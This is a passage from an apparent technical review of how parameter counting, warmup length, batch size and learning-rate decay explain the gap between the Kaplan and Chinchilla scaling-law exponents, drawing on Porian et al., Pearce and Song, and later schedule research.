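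All five lines fit their points closely. On RefinedWeb, R² (the share of the variation the line accounts for) is at least 0.993 for every line, and it is highest, at 0.999, for the reproduction with an exponent of 0.835. A close straight-line fit on this plot is therefore not evidence that the recipe was sound.

### Counting the output layer

The largest single drop, 0.129, came from counting the output layer in the model size and the compute, with no change to the training. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out because their models used one matrix as both the embedding and the output layer. Looking up a token's vector in the embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer multiplies by the entire matrix to score every token in the vocabulary.

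The output layer grows only in proportion to the model's width, so it makes up most of a small model. With a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens and a width of 96, the smallest model has 4.84 million parameters in its output layer and only 0.33 million in its other linear layers. The Kaplan count therefore excludes 93.5% of these parameters in the smallest model, compared with 8.4% in the largest.

Since compute is 6ND, the omission shrinks N* and C by the same factor. On a logarithmic plot of N* against C, each point moves down along a line of slope one. Points for small models move a long way and points for large models hardly move, which pulls the fitted slope up towards one. The omission also distorts the comparison between models at the same nominal compute, because the smallest model actually uses 15.6 times its counted compute and the largest only 1.09 times. Small models therefore receive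 extra, uncounted training and look better than they should.

Attention, the comparison of each token with earlier ones, is a useful contrast because 6ND omits its compute too. In these models, attention adds 11% to the compute of the smallest, 21% in the middle of the range and 10% for the largest. An error this steady should shift the line without changing its slope. When Porian and colleagues counted attention, the four exponents after the reproduction became 0.717, 0.622, 0.577 and 0.505, each within 0.02 of its earlier value. The predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute rose from 77 to 94 billion parameters.

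The counting problem can easily recur. The raw data behind the 2020 study are not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) substitutes 238 of Porian and colleagues' runs, with the long warmup and the Kaplan decay. It lists their sizes as 332,000 to 902 million parameters. This range appears to mix the two counts, because the lower figure matches the smallest model without its output layer and the upper figure matches the largest model with it. Mixing the counts would stretch the low end of any fit in N.

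### A warmup longer than the run

Correcting the warmup next lowered the exponent from 0.706 to 0.602. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which is a reasonable 1.2% of a full run. But small models were still warming up, or had barely finished, at the points in training where they took their compute-optimal readings.

At the smallest budget of 1.25 × 10^16 FLOPs, the 5-million-parameter model trains on about 400 million tokens and stops a quarter of the way through the warmup, with the learning rate at a quarter of its peak. A model twice as large trains on half as many tokens and stops at an eighth of the peak. Because the learning rate rises linearly from near zero, halving the tokens cuts its sum over training to a quarter. Larger models are therefore at a disadvantage because they train on less text and at a lower average learning rate.

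At small compute budgets, the long warmup pushes the apparent optimum towards small models trained for a long time. Porian and colleagues describe small models as "forced" to use more tokens than they should need, in order to get past the warmup. Once the budget is large enough to do that, the optimal number of tokens grows slowly, so most extra compute goes into model size and the fitted exponent for model size is high. In the fits, the optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.29 with the long warmup and 0.40 with the shorter one.

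If the best run has 20 tokens per parameter, the problem affects six of the twelve budgets, those below about 7 × 10^17 FLOPs, because the run ends before 1.57 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues point out the same pattern in the 2020 paper's plot of training steps, where the best number of steps was below or close to 3,000 at many budgets.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the warmup steps when they fitted a formula to their learning curves, but the formula still implied an exponent of 0.71. Dropping those measurements could not solve the problem, because every later point on a learning curve still includes the 3,000 warmup steps in its compute, and a model that has just finished that long warmup is still behind one that warmed up quickly.

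Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts for as many tokens as the model has parameters. For the smallest model at the Kaplan batch size, that is only ten steps. With this warmup, the best number of training tokens was always at least five times the warmup length.

They checked the rule on a model of 108 million parameters trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups between a quarter of N and eight times N gave losses from 3.528 to 3.546 nats. At sixteen times N, or 1.7 billion tokens, warmup took up four-fifths of the run and the loss rose to 3.586, only about 0.06 nats above the best setting. That difference would be easy to overlook in a single model, but IsoFLOP curves are shallow enough for it to move their lowest point.

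The rule sets warmup by model size, but the problem it solves depends on the length of the run. For compute-optimal runs, scaling warmup with model size is equivalent to scaling it with run length if tokens per parameter stay constant. But a large model trained briefly still gets a warmup that is long relative to its run. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) addresses run length directly by fitting a law for how warmup affects loss and using short runs to choose the warmup for longer ones.

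### Decay makes little difference to the allocation

After correcting the counting and the warmup, Porian and colleagues could test Hoffmann and colleagues' hypothesis about learning-rate decay. As in the Kaplan readings, the learning rate had hardly decayed in their runs up to this point, because the best run at every budget used fewer than 10 billion tokens.

Porian et al. therefore gave each run its own cosine learning-rate schedule. At every compute budget, they chose seven models, with between 1 and 100 tokens per parameter, and trained each from the start, decaying the learning rate to 1% of its peak by the end of the run. The exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571. The choice of 1% mattered little, since final rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the peak gave losses within 0.004 nats of one another in a separate test.

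For the last experiment, Porian and colleagues used a separate set of trial runs to choose the batch size, learning rate and AdamW β2 for each model size. They went back to a constant learning rate after the warmup instead of building on the previous experiment, so the resulting exponent of 0.497 should be compared with 0.602, not 0.571. The fixed batch size had left small runs with very few updates. The tuned batch sizes range from 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

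Tuning lowered the exponent by 0.105, and the best number of tokens per parameter then stayed between 14 and 16 at every budget on RefinedWeb. The same settings also worked on OpenWebText2 without retuning, giving an exponent of 0.518.

These results rule out missing learning-rate decay as the main cause of the Kaplan exponent. Matching the decay to each run removed 0.03 of a total difference of 0.34, and the tuned runs reached an exponent of one half without decay. In their talk slides, Porian and colleagues call decay "not crucial for correct scaling". The 0.03 change may still be real, because it is in the direction Hoffmann and colleagues predicted, it appears on both datasets, and the two intervals on RefinedWeb only just meet.

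Whether Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong depends on whether their hypothesis covers the warmup as well as the decay. They argued that a fixed schedule makes short runs look less effective than they are. That argument fits the warmup well, and correcting the warmup lowered the exponent by about 0.10. Anyone who followed their advice by shrinking the entire Kaplan schedule to fit each run would have shortened the warmup in proportion, fixing the problem without knowing which part of the schedule caused it.

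Porian and colleagues did not train tuned models with a matched cosine, although that is closest to what a developer would do. If decay lowered the tuned exponent by the same 0.03, it would be about 0.47, still within the 0.46 to 0.50 range from Hoffmann and colleagues' three approaches. Porian and colleagues also did not add decay to the original recipe with its long warmup, so the 0.03 applies only to runs with a short warmup.

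### Tuning first or last

When several faults affect the same runs, how much each one appears to contribute can depend on the order in which they are fixed. In one relevant experiment, Porian and colleagues used the tuned settings but kept the long warmup and the uncounted output layer, and they got an exponent of 0.717, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.72.

| Order | Drop from tuning | Drop from output layer and warmup together |
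|---|---|---|
| Tuning last | 0.105 | 0.233 |
| Tuning first | 0.118 | 0.220 |

Changing the order of the repairs moves only 0.013 from one column to the other, which is about the size of the measurement error, so tuning accounts for roughly a third of the total in either order. Testing both orders supports this result more strongly than a single sequence of repairs could.

Nobody has run the same check on the other two corrections. The split between the output layer (0.129) and the warmup (0.104) comes from applying the corrections in only one order, and there is reason to expect the two to interact. Leaving the output layer out of the count gives small models many more tokens at a given nominal budget, so some of them train past the end of the warmup. Correcting the warmup first might therefore have produced a different drop. Together the two corrections account for about two-thirds of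 the difference, but the exact division between them is uncertain.

The experiment also tests the batch-size correction that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated, without retraining, from their formula for the critical batch size. Retraining with suitable batches, with the other two faults left in place, gave an exponent of 0.717 and about 0.73 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's compute. Kaplan's adjusted law gives an exponent of 0.73 and 0.8 trillion parameters. The calculated correction was therefore nearly the right size, but the match doesn't test the formula alone, because the tuned runs also used different learning rates and AdamW β2 values.

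Porian and colleagues find the same combination in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan and colleagues, 2020), which covered images, video and other data as well as text. That study also left out the output layer and used a long warmup, but it tuned the settings of its smaller models. Its exponents are also roughly in line with 0.73.

### How each correction changes the loss

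Porian and colleagues also plotted the lowest loss they could reach at each compute budget, and the corrections rank very differently by this measure. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, but made no significant difference at the largest. The benefit of cosine decay instead grew with compute, and the decay seemed to make the loss fall faster as budgets increased.

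Learning-rate decay therefore has the largest effect of these settings on a large model's loss but the smallest on the allocation exponent. It lowers the loss of all models at a given compute budget by similar amounts, so the best model size barely changes. A long warmup or an oversized batch hurts short runs most, and mainly at small budgets, which changes the fitted exponent.

Errors in the Kaplan recipe nearly cancel on this plot. The long warmup and large batch raise the loss of small runs, which moves the curve up, while leaving out the output layer understates their compute, which moves it left. The reproduction's loss curve therefore lies almost on top of the curve from the fully tuned runs, even though the reproduction gives an exponent of 0.835 and the tuned runs give 0.497. Porian and colleagues think this overlap may be a coincidence. A researcher who compared only the best losses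 would have had little reason to suspect the recipe.

Extrapolation is a better test. Porian and colleagues fitted each loss curve with a power law plus a constant floor, using part of the data, and checked it against larger budgets. Only the curve from the tuned runs predicted them well:

L = 128.93 · C^(−0.106) + 2.01.

The irreducible loss is much too high in the other fits, at 3.23 nats for the runs with a corrected warmup and 3.08 nats for those with cosine decay. We know this because a tuned model with 901 million parameters later reached 2.943 nats on the same text.

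That model was trained to test the tuned fit, using about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, three times the largest budget in the grid. The formula above gives about 3.01 nats for it, slightly more than the measured value, and Porian and colleagues consider the result consistent with the trend. The floor is less certain, because adding one measurement to the fit lowered it from 2.01 to 1.78, and adding another lowered it to 1.68.

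Porian and colleagues conclude that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen settings. This test has an advantage over checking whether the plot of N* against C is straight, because that plot was straight under every recipe they tried. Their evidence comes from five experiments on each of two datasets, and a poor recipe could presumably also produce a predictable loss curve if its errors grew or shrank as a power of compute.

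### Tuning at 20 tokens per parameter

Porian et al. tuned their settings on trial runs that all used 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. This could make the result circular, because settings tuned at that ratio should favour runs that use it. The best ratio might then come out near 20 at every compute budget because of the tuning alone, and a constant ratio means an exponent of one half.

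Porian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond with an argument and a calculation. They argue that the original settings already suited small models trained on many tokens, since those runs had enough steps even with large batches, so tuning specifically for them should improve results little.

For the calculation, they used the losses recorded partway through the trial runs. When a run trains to 20 tokens per parameter with a constant learning rate, its loss at 5 or 10 tokens per parameter is a fair estimate of the final loss of a run that stops there. From these losses, they estimated the best settings for token-to-parameter ratios from 2 to 20, and how much those settings would have lowered each model's loss. The reduction was less than 0.01 nats for models above 15 million parameters at ratios above 10. They then subtracted the reductions from the measured losses and fitted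 the line again.

Porian et al. had enough data to adjust for ideal tuning at the eight smallest budgets. Over those budgets, the adjustment lowered the exponent from 0.483 to 0.457. They report that ideal tuning moves the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from Kaplan's value. Without the two smallest budgets, however, the adjustment raises the exponent from 0.489 to 0.500, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. These results don't suggest that better tuning would bring back an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7.

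The calculation is weaker for long runs. No trial run went beyond 20 tokens per parameter, so Porian and colleagues assumed that the savings between 20 and 30 mirror those below 20. If special settings helped long runs more than that, the best models would be smaller than the fit indicates, and the effect on the exponent would depend on how the benefit changed with scale. They also cite the good result on OpenWebText2 in their defence, but it does little to rule out this bias, because those runs used the same settings and would share it.

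The best ratio on RefinedWeb was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter, clearly below the 20 used for tuning. The tuning may have pulled the ratio towards 20, but it did not force it to be 20. Porian and colleagues also trained their largest model, at about 15 tokens per parameter, with 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate, and none did better than the predicted one. The predicted settings therefore worked, at least near the optimum, for a model four times the size of the largest one in the tuning trials.

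### How far the result extends

Chinchilla's compute budget is about 23,000 times the largest in the grid. At that budget, the tuned line predicts an optimal size of 77 billion parameters, with an interval of 70 to 86 billion, and Chinchilla has 70 billion. The prediction agrees closely with the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but this agreement doesn't show that either law is right at that budget, because nobody has measured the best size there.

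Software faults may also have caused some of the larger OpenWebText2 runs to see the same text up to four times. Porian and colleagues expect this to have little effect, but repetition may matter on this dataset. DeepSeek had earlier found an exponent of 0.578 on it and credited the high quality of the text. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.518, suspect that DeepSeek's exponent was higher because its runs repeated data, since the dataset was small for its compute budgets. No one has tested either explanation directly.

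Porian and colleagues point out that all three faults fade with scale. In a model with 500 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the output layer holds about 12% of the parameters, the Kaplan warmup would take up 16% of the 10 billion tokens, and the Kaplan batch size would still allow some 19,000 steps. Most of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained were larger than this. Their other explanation for the disagreement, model size, has received less attention than the schedule, but these experiments support it. With models as large as theirs, even the 2020 recipe would probably have given an exponent much closer to one half.

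## Pearce and Song 2024: how parameters were counted at small scale

Pearce and Song worked on the same disagreement at the same time as Porian and colleagues, and explained most of it without appealing to training settings. They assumed the Chinchilla loss surface was correct, rewrote it in terms of Kaplan's parameter count, and calculated the exponent they would expect to measure on models as small as Kaplan's. They got 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. The calculation uses only published figures, and they then checked the result with a small training experiment.

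### From one count to the other

Let N be the total number of parameters and n the number without the embedding matrix. In both studies the width d was typically about 40 times the number of layers, so Kaplan's formula for n comes to about 0.3·d³. The embedding matrix grows only in proportion to d, or as the cube root of n. Hence

N = n + ω·n^(1/3).

Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models listed in the Chinchilla paper, which have 44 million to 16 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. When they left the exponent free, they got 0.34, very close to the expected one third, and ω was 47,491. Under this fit, the embedding matrix is as large as the rest of the model when n is about 10 million. A model with n = 10,000 has over a million parameters in total.

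### Why the new curve bends

The number of training tokens D is the same under either count. Kaplan's compute is c = 6nD, so D = c/(6n), and the Chinchilla surface becomes

L = E + A/(n + ω·n^(1/3))^α + B/(c/(6n))^β.

Suppose c stays fixed and n rises by one percent. D falls by one percent, so the data term rises by β percent. The total N rises by only t percent, where

t = (n + ω·n^(1/3)/3) / (n + ω·n^(1/3)),

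so the size term falls by α·t percent. The factor t is close to one third in a model that is nearly all embedding matrix and close to one in a very large model. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

α·t·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

Putting c/(6n) in place of D and solving for c gives

c = 6n · (βB·N^α / (αA·t))^(1/β).

This would be a power law if t were constant and N were a power of n. Both conditions hold at the two extremes of model size. For tiny models, N grows as n^(1/3), and the best n grows as c to the power β/(α/3 + β). For huge models, N and n are the same, and the exponent is the usual β/(α + β). In between, t rises from one third to one, so the line curves.

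The slope of the line at any one size is a local exponent, g. It follows from

1/g = 1 + (α·t − u)/β,

where u is the percentage by which t rises when n rises by one percent. If s is the embedding matrix's share of N, then t = 1 − 2s/3 and u = 4s(1−s)/(9t). A rising t means that each further increase in n does more for the total size than the last one did, so the best n grows faster than it otherwise would.

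For their plots Pearce and Song used constants from a later refit of the Chinchilla data, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With n at one million, the embedding matrix holds 83% of the parameters, t is 0.449 and u is 0.142, so

1/g = 1 + (0.156 − 0.142)/0.366 = 1.04, and g = 0.96.

With n at one billion, the share is 4.5%, t is 0.970 and u is 0.020, so

1/g = 1 + (0.337 − 0.020)/0.366 = 1.87, and g = 0.54.

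| Parameters without embedding matrix (n) | Total parameters (N) | Share in embedding matrix | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 million | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |

The exponent for total parameters is 0.51 in every row. Kaplan's models had n between 768 and 1.5 billion, so a straight line fitted to them would average over local exponents from 0.53 to 0.98. To imitate this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 model sizes across that range, picked the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with those Hoffmann and colleagues published.

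The agreement with 0.73 depends on the range of model sizes. By the same formula, restricting n to between 100,000 and 10 million would give an exponent of about 0.92. The calculation also extrapolates the Chinchilla surface far below the data it was fitted to. The smallest simulated model has about 440,000 parameters in total, a hundredth of the smallest that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and roughly four and a half of the six orders of magnitude in n lie below their data. The analysis therefore gives good reason to expect an exponent well above one half, but little reason to expect 0.73 in particular.

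### Training runs with under five million parameters

Pearce and Song trained five models on a collection of books, in the part of the range where the surface is least reliable. The models had 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The three smaller ones saw 262 million tokens and the two larger ones 524 million. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so even at a width of 16 the embedding matrix has 804,000 parameters, which must have been nearly all of the smallest model. Each model used the best of four learning rates, held constant. The fitted exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding matrix.

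They then kept the total count and varied the learning rate and its decay.

| Peak learning rate | Decay | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best for each model | One cosine per model | 0.46 |
| Best for each model | Six cosines of different lengths per model | 0.49 |

Choosing the learning rate for each model lowered the exponent by 0.09, about a third of the effect of changing how parameters were counted. Decay changed it by 0.03 at most. Using several cosine schedules instead of one raised the exponent slightly, although Hoffmann and colleagues expected this to lower it. This result means little because there were only five model sizes and the exponents were reported without error ranges. The single cosine schedule also ended with the run, whereas Kaplan's schedule continued long after the point where the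 losses were read. The largest run used about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, roughly the smallest budget in Porian and colleagues' experiments.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) later repeated the main comparison with larger models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048 and a context of 100 tokens. When they counted embeddings, the ratio of the exponents for model size and data was 0.94, close to Chinchilla's ratio of one. Without embeddings, the exponent for model size was 0.742. They used the same learning-rate schedule for both fits. However, the matching exponent for data was 0.386, so the two add up to 1.128, when they should add up to one if compute is 6ND. The closeness of 0.742 to Kaplan's figure is therefore partly luck. They also suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models.

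### Loss against compute

The Kaplan and Chinchilla fits also differ in how fast the loss falls with compute. In Kaplan's fit, the best loss falls as C^(−0.057). On the Chinchilla surface, the part of the loss above the irreducible level E falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β) is 0.155 with the published constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. Pearce and Song attribute this roughly threefold difference in exponents to the same method of counting parameters at small scale, and to the fact that Kaplan's formula omits E.

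A formula without E treats the whole loss as if it could shrink to zero. If only L − E shrinks, the slope of log L against log C is γ·(L − E)/L. At a loss of 3 nats, with E at 1.82, only 39% of the loss can shrink, so the slope is 0.07 instead of 0.178. Barkeshli and colleagues saw the same kind of error in a fit of loss against model size. For six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, leaving out the constant term nearly halved the exponent.

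A missing E should have been easy to notice, because the slope flattens as the loss approaches the floor. Against total compute, the plot is visibly curved, with the slope falling from 0.13 at 7 nats to 0.05 at 2.5 nats. Kaplan's count removes most of this curvature, because it understates the compute of small models most and so stretches the left-hand end of the plot, which would otherwise be steepest. On the rewritten surface the slope averages 0.065 between n = 10,000 and one million, 0.077 between 10 and 100 million, and 0.060 between 100 million and one billion. Such a plot looks straight, and Pearce and Song suspect that this is why Kaplan and colleagues chose a formula without a floor. Fitted to the simulated curves, that formula gives exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, still somewhat above 0.057. Porian and colleagues also attribute the near-perfect power law to the count, and add that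 Hoffmann and colleagues trained with larger budgets, where the loss is closer to its floor.

### Counting and warmup compete for the same gap

Kaplan's models used one matrix as both the embedding and the output layer. Pearce and Song add it back to the parameter count as embedding parameters, and Porian and colleagues add it back as the output layer, so the two studies make the same correction. Both found that this correction made more difference than any other single change, that the learning rate needs tuning at small scale, and that a constant learning rate is enough to get an exponent near one half.

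The two papers differ on how much the counting method explains. Changing it moved the exponent by about 0.25 in Pearce and Song's runs, but by 0.13 in the larger models of Porian and colleagues, who were still using the long warmup and oversized batches at that stage. Some difference is expected, because smaller models have a larger share of their parameters in the omitted matrix.

Neither the analysis nor the experiment reaches the raw Kaplan exponent of 0.88. Porian and colleagues attribute the gap to the absence of the long-warmup problem, but their own results suggest that batch size is at least as important, since their tuned runs stayed at 0.717 even with the long warmup. The Chinchilla surface describes runs without Kaplan's batch-size problem, so the fair comparison is with the adjusted 0.73.

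Warmup is harder to reconcile. If the counting method alone raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.73, it accounts for the whole gap, yet shortening the warmup lowered the exponent by 0.10 in real training runs. The loss surface has no term for warmup, so a calculation based on it cannot show that warmup had no effect. The retraining is better evidence of what happened in Kaplan's runs. The two effects may also overlap, so their separate contributions need not add up to the total. Leaving the output layer out of the parameter count for the tuned, short-warmup runs would isolate the effect of counting, but neither study reports the resulting exponent.

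The analysis does show that parameter counting alone could have produced a large error, even if every model had been trained perfectly. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues support this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), using the real Chinchilla losses. They added the same number to every model's parameter count and refitted the surface. As that number went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the size exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the data exponent β hardly changed. With β near 0.37, that moves the allocation exponent from about 0.65 to 0.43. A fixed addition changes α because it alters a small model's size by a larger percentage than a big model's. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α almost unchanged.

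### What "total parameters" means

Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies report total parameters and total compute, and include a floor when fitting the loss. This removes a bias at small scale and makes exponents from different studies easier to compare. It does not correct for warmup or batch size. "Total" is also ambiguous when a model has separate matrices for its embedding and output layer. If N includes both, 6ND overstates the compute.

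The choice of which parameters to count can change the fitted exponent a great deal. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained 19 small models whose units send all-or-nothing spikes. The two vocabulary matrices held 15 to 67% of the parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.748 when neither matrix was counted, 0.624 when only the output layer was counted, and 0.556 when both were. All three lines fitted about equally well. The 0.556 figure is uncertain because there were only four compute budgets, and it ranged from 0.532 to 0.615 when they left out one budget at a time.

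The term "non-embedding" is also unclear. Pearce and Song list the study behind MiniCPM, a small Chinese language model, among those that followed Kaplan's approach, but Porian and colleagues say it counted the output layer, as their own study did. The Chinchilla counts are uncertain too. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated them from the published dimensions of each model and got totals that differed from the printed ones by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Refitting with the recalculated totals still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because the discrepancy was nearly proportional to model size and so did not change the slope of the fitted line much.

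Total parameters may also be the wrong count for predicting loss. Kaplan and colleagues got cleaner curves without embeddings, and *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that a law fitted without them extrapolated better to larger models, though both counts did equally well near the fitted data. Li and colleagues refitted the models of Porian and colleagues without embedding parameters and got substantially different laws, and the differences grew at large scale. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the choice of count made little difference once they had tuned small models thoroughly. The count that best predicts loss may not give the right allocation exponent, because prediction depends on how well N tracks what a model can learn, while allocation also depends on whether 6ND matches the compute each model used.

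## Learning-rate schedules in scaling fits since 2024

When Porian and colleagues matched the decay to each run, the exponent they measured fell only from 0.602 to 0.571, but the loss of their larger models clearly dropped. Recent work on learning-rate schedules helps explain how both can be true. It has also greatly reduced the compute needed to include decay in a scaling study, and produced formulas that predict the loss from the whole schedule.

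### What decay does to a run

Researchers often picture the loss late in training as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Lasting progress comes from moving along the floor, which takes many steps at a high learning rate. But the randomness in each gradient pushes the weights partway up the walls.

A one-dimensional example shows what this costs. Let x be the distance from the valley floor, let the loss rise as hx²/2, and let each gradient contain random noise with variance σ². A step with learning rate η is then

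x ← x − η·(h·x + noise).

The slope pulls x back towards zero while the noise pushes it away. The two balance when the average of x² is about ησ²/(2h), which gives

average extra loss ≈ ησ²/4.

The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, however steep the walls are, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 90% of it once the weights have settled. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for a quadratic loss with many directions.

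Decaying the learning rate too early also stops a run short of the lowest point on the valley floor. The curvature h along the floor is tiny, and the remaining distance shrinks as exp(−h·S), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which early decay keeps small.

Measurements on language models fit this picture. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tracked the weights of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. While the learning rate was constant, the weights changed a lot at each step but the loss improved little. During the decay, the weights changed less and the loss fell faster. In a 0.2-billion-parameter model, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions once the decay began, as expected if the weights had stopped bouncing between the valley walls. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues measured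 the loss along a straight line between a model's weights before and after the decay. The loss fell smoothly along it, so the decay seems to take the model further down the valley it is already in.

### A lower loss with the same best model size

That decay lowers the loss does not mean that it changes the exponents of the loss surface, or the best split between parameters and tokens. Suppose that runs at a constant rate follow the Chinchilla formula, and that decay lowers the loss by an amount Δ. If Δ is the same for every run, then

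L = (E − Δ) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

If training without learning-rate decay raises every loss by the same amount, say 0.1 nats, only the fitted irreducible loss E changes. The formula for the best model size does not contain E, so the fit would still give the right size.

Now let Δ depend on the number of tokens. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger trains on 1% fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where

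α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + D·Δ′(D).

The left side is the gain from a larger model, and the right side is the harm from training on fewer tokens. If decay helps long runs more than short ones, Δ′ is positive, so each additional token helps more and the best model is smaller.

For example, if Δ grows by 0.01 nats for every tenfold increase in D, the last term is 0.0043 at every scale. On the published Chinchilla surface, β·B/D^β falls from 0.20 at 7 billion tokens to 0.046 at 1.4 trillion, so the last term rises from 2% to 9% of that value. Over a narrow range of scales, this has the same effect as lowering β from 0.28 to 0.27 near 7 billion tokens, or to 0.26 near 1.4 trillion. Since a = β/(α+β), the allocation exponent a falls from 0.45 to about 0.43 at the largest scale.

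A reduction that shrinks as D grows can have a different effect. If learning-rate decay removed a fixed 20% of the data term, B would fall by 20% and β would not change. The best model would be 43% larger at every compute budget, with about half as many tokens per parameter, but the slope of the line would stay the same.

The benefit may also grow with model size, which would favour larger models and counteract the effect of D. If the benefit depends only on the product of N and D, and therefore only on compute, every run on an IsoFLOP curve gains equally and the curve's lowest point does not move. This would explain what Porian and colleagues found.

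### The cost of giving every run its own decay

A training run with a constant learning rate gives a usable loss at any point, because stopping it there produces the same model as planning to stop there, whereas a run with a cosine schedule gives one only at the end. Porian and colleagues needed 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs per experiment with a fixed schedule, and 2.99 × 10^20 per experiment with a separate cosine run at every budget.

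The factor of about two comes from the spacing of their budgets, each of which was twice the one before. Training a model separately at the largest budget, half of it, a quarter of it and so on costs

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... ≈ 2

times as much as the largest run alone. Closer spacing would have cost more. With budgets a factor of 1.4 apart, the sum would approach 3.5. Across their two datasets, the constant rate saved Porian and colleagues more compute than they spent on tuning the optimiser.

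However, a constant learning rate leaves noise in the loss. A cooldown schedule removes it with little extra compute by branching several short decays off one long run. If each decay lasts a tenth of its run, the grid of Porian and colleagues would take about 10% more compute than the constant-rate runs alone.

Hägele and colleagues tested whether this shortcut gives the same losses as cosine. They trained models with 33 to 360 million parameters on 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. For the cosine schedule, they trained each model from scratch for each length. For the cooldown, they trained each model once at a constant learning rate and branched off three linear decays, each lasting 20% of the run. They set the constant rate to half the cosine peak, which had worked best in an earlier test.

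The two methods gave almost identical losses for the same N and D, so a loss surface fitted to either set should have nearly the same exponents. One method used about half as much compute as the other. The losses also matched for a model with 8 billion parameters, although it was trained on only 12 billion tokens, which is very few for a model of that size.

Hägele and colleagues estimated how much compute the method would have saved on the Chinchilla models, assuming four runs per model at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs require training on a total of 70 tokens per parameter. One run to 25, plus decays a tenth as long as each of the other three runs, requires 29.5. Across all the models, this reduces the estimated compute from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOPs.

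The length and shape of the cooldown matter too. Hägele and colleagues found that, for a model with 124 million parameters, a cooldown had to last between 10% and 20% of the run before it began to outperform a cosine schedule. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a decay over the last 5% nearly matched cosine if the learning rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Hu and colleagues found that 10% of the run was enough but 2.5% was too short. A study that uses a fixed number of cooldown steps, or a very small fraction of the run, could therefore leave more noise in some runs than in others, and this error would also change with scale.

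### MiniCPM's 192 tokens per parameter

Hu and colleagues also used cooldowns for a full scaling fit. They trained models of six sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and branched off six decays from each, starting at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted the Chinchilla loss surface to the losses on five held-out datasets. The average exponents were α = 0.29 and β = 0.23, and the best ratio was 192 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla.

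The fitted exponents give an allocation exponent of 0.23/0.52, or 0.44, close to the 0.45 from the published Chinchilla constants, so almost all of the disagreement is in the intercept. At a given compute budget, a ratio of 192 tokens per parameter means a model about a third of the size the Chinchilla fit gives, trained on about three times as much text.

Hu and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to better training methods since Chinchilla, which they think let a small model absorb more data. As support, they used published loss curves for Meta's Llama 2 models to estimate where a larger model would overtake a smaller one. Their figures imply a best ratio of roughly 70 to 100. They call the estimate rough because the Llama models used cosine decay, so they had to guess what the losses partway through training would have been with a cooldown.

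Porian and colleagues object that their models include most of the advances in Llama 2 and still do best at about 15 tokens per parameter. This is strong evidence against the explanation, at least for models below a billion parameters. The cooldown is also an unlikely cause, because Hägele and colleagues got the same losses with cooldown and cosine schedules.

The fit itself is a more likely source of the difference. None of the fitted runs began its decay after more than 60 tokens per parameter, so the supposed optimum lies at more than three times the largest ratio in the data. The ratio is also very sensitive to the fitted constants. On the Chinchilla surface it is proportional to

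(βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)).

With Hu and colleagues' exponents, the outer power is 3.8, so a 20% error in βB/αA would double the ratio of tokens to parameters, and an 80% error would raise it from 20 to 192. Differences in how the two studies counted parameters could add to this, since leaving out some of a small model's parameters raises its apparent tokens per parameter.

Hu and colleagues also cite as evidence a model with 36 million parameters that could match one with 170 million, but it needed about four times the compute, which works out to about 3,600 tokens per parameter. The comparison shows that small models keep improving for a long time, which is useful for anyone who wants a model that takes little compute to run. It does not show that 192 tokens per parameter is the best ratio for a fixed training budget.

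### Formulas that include the schedule

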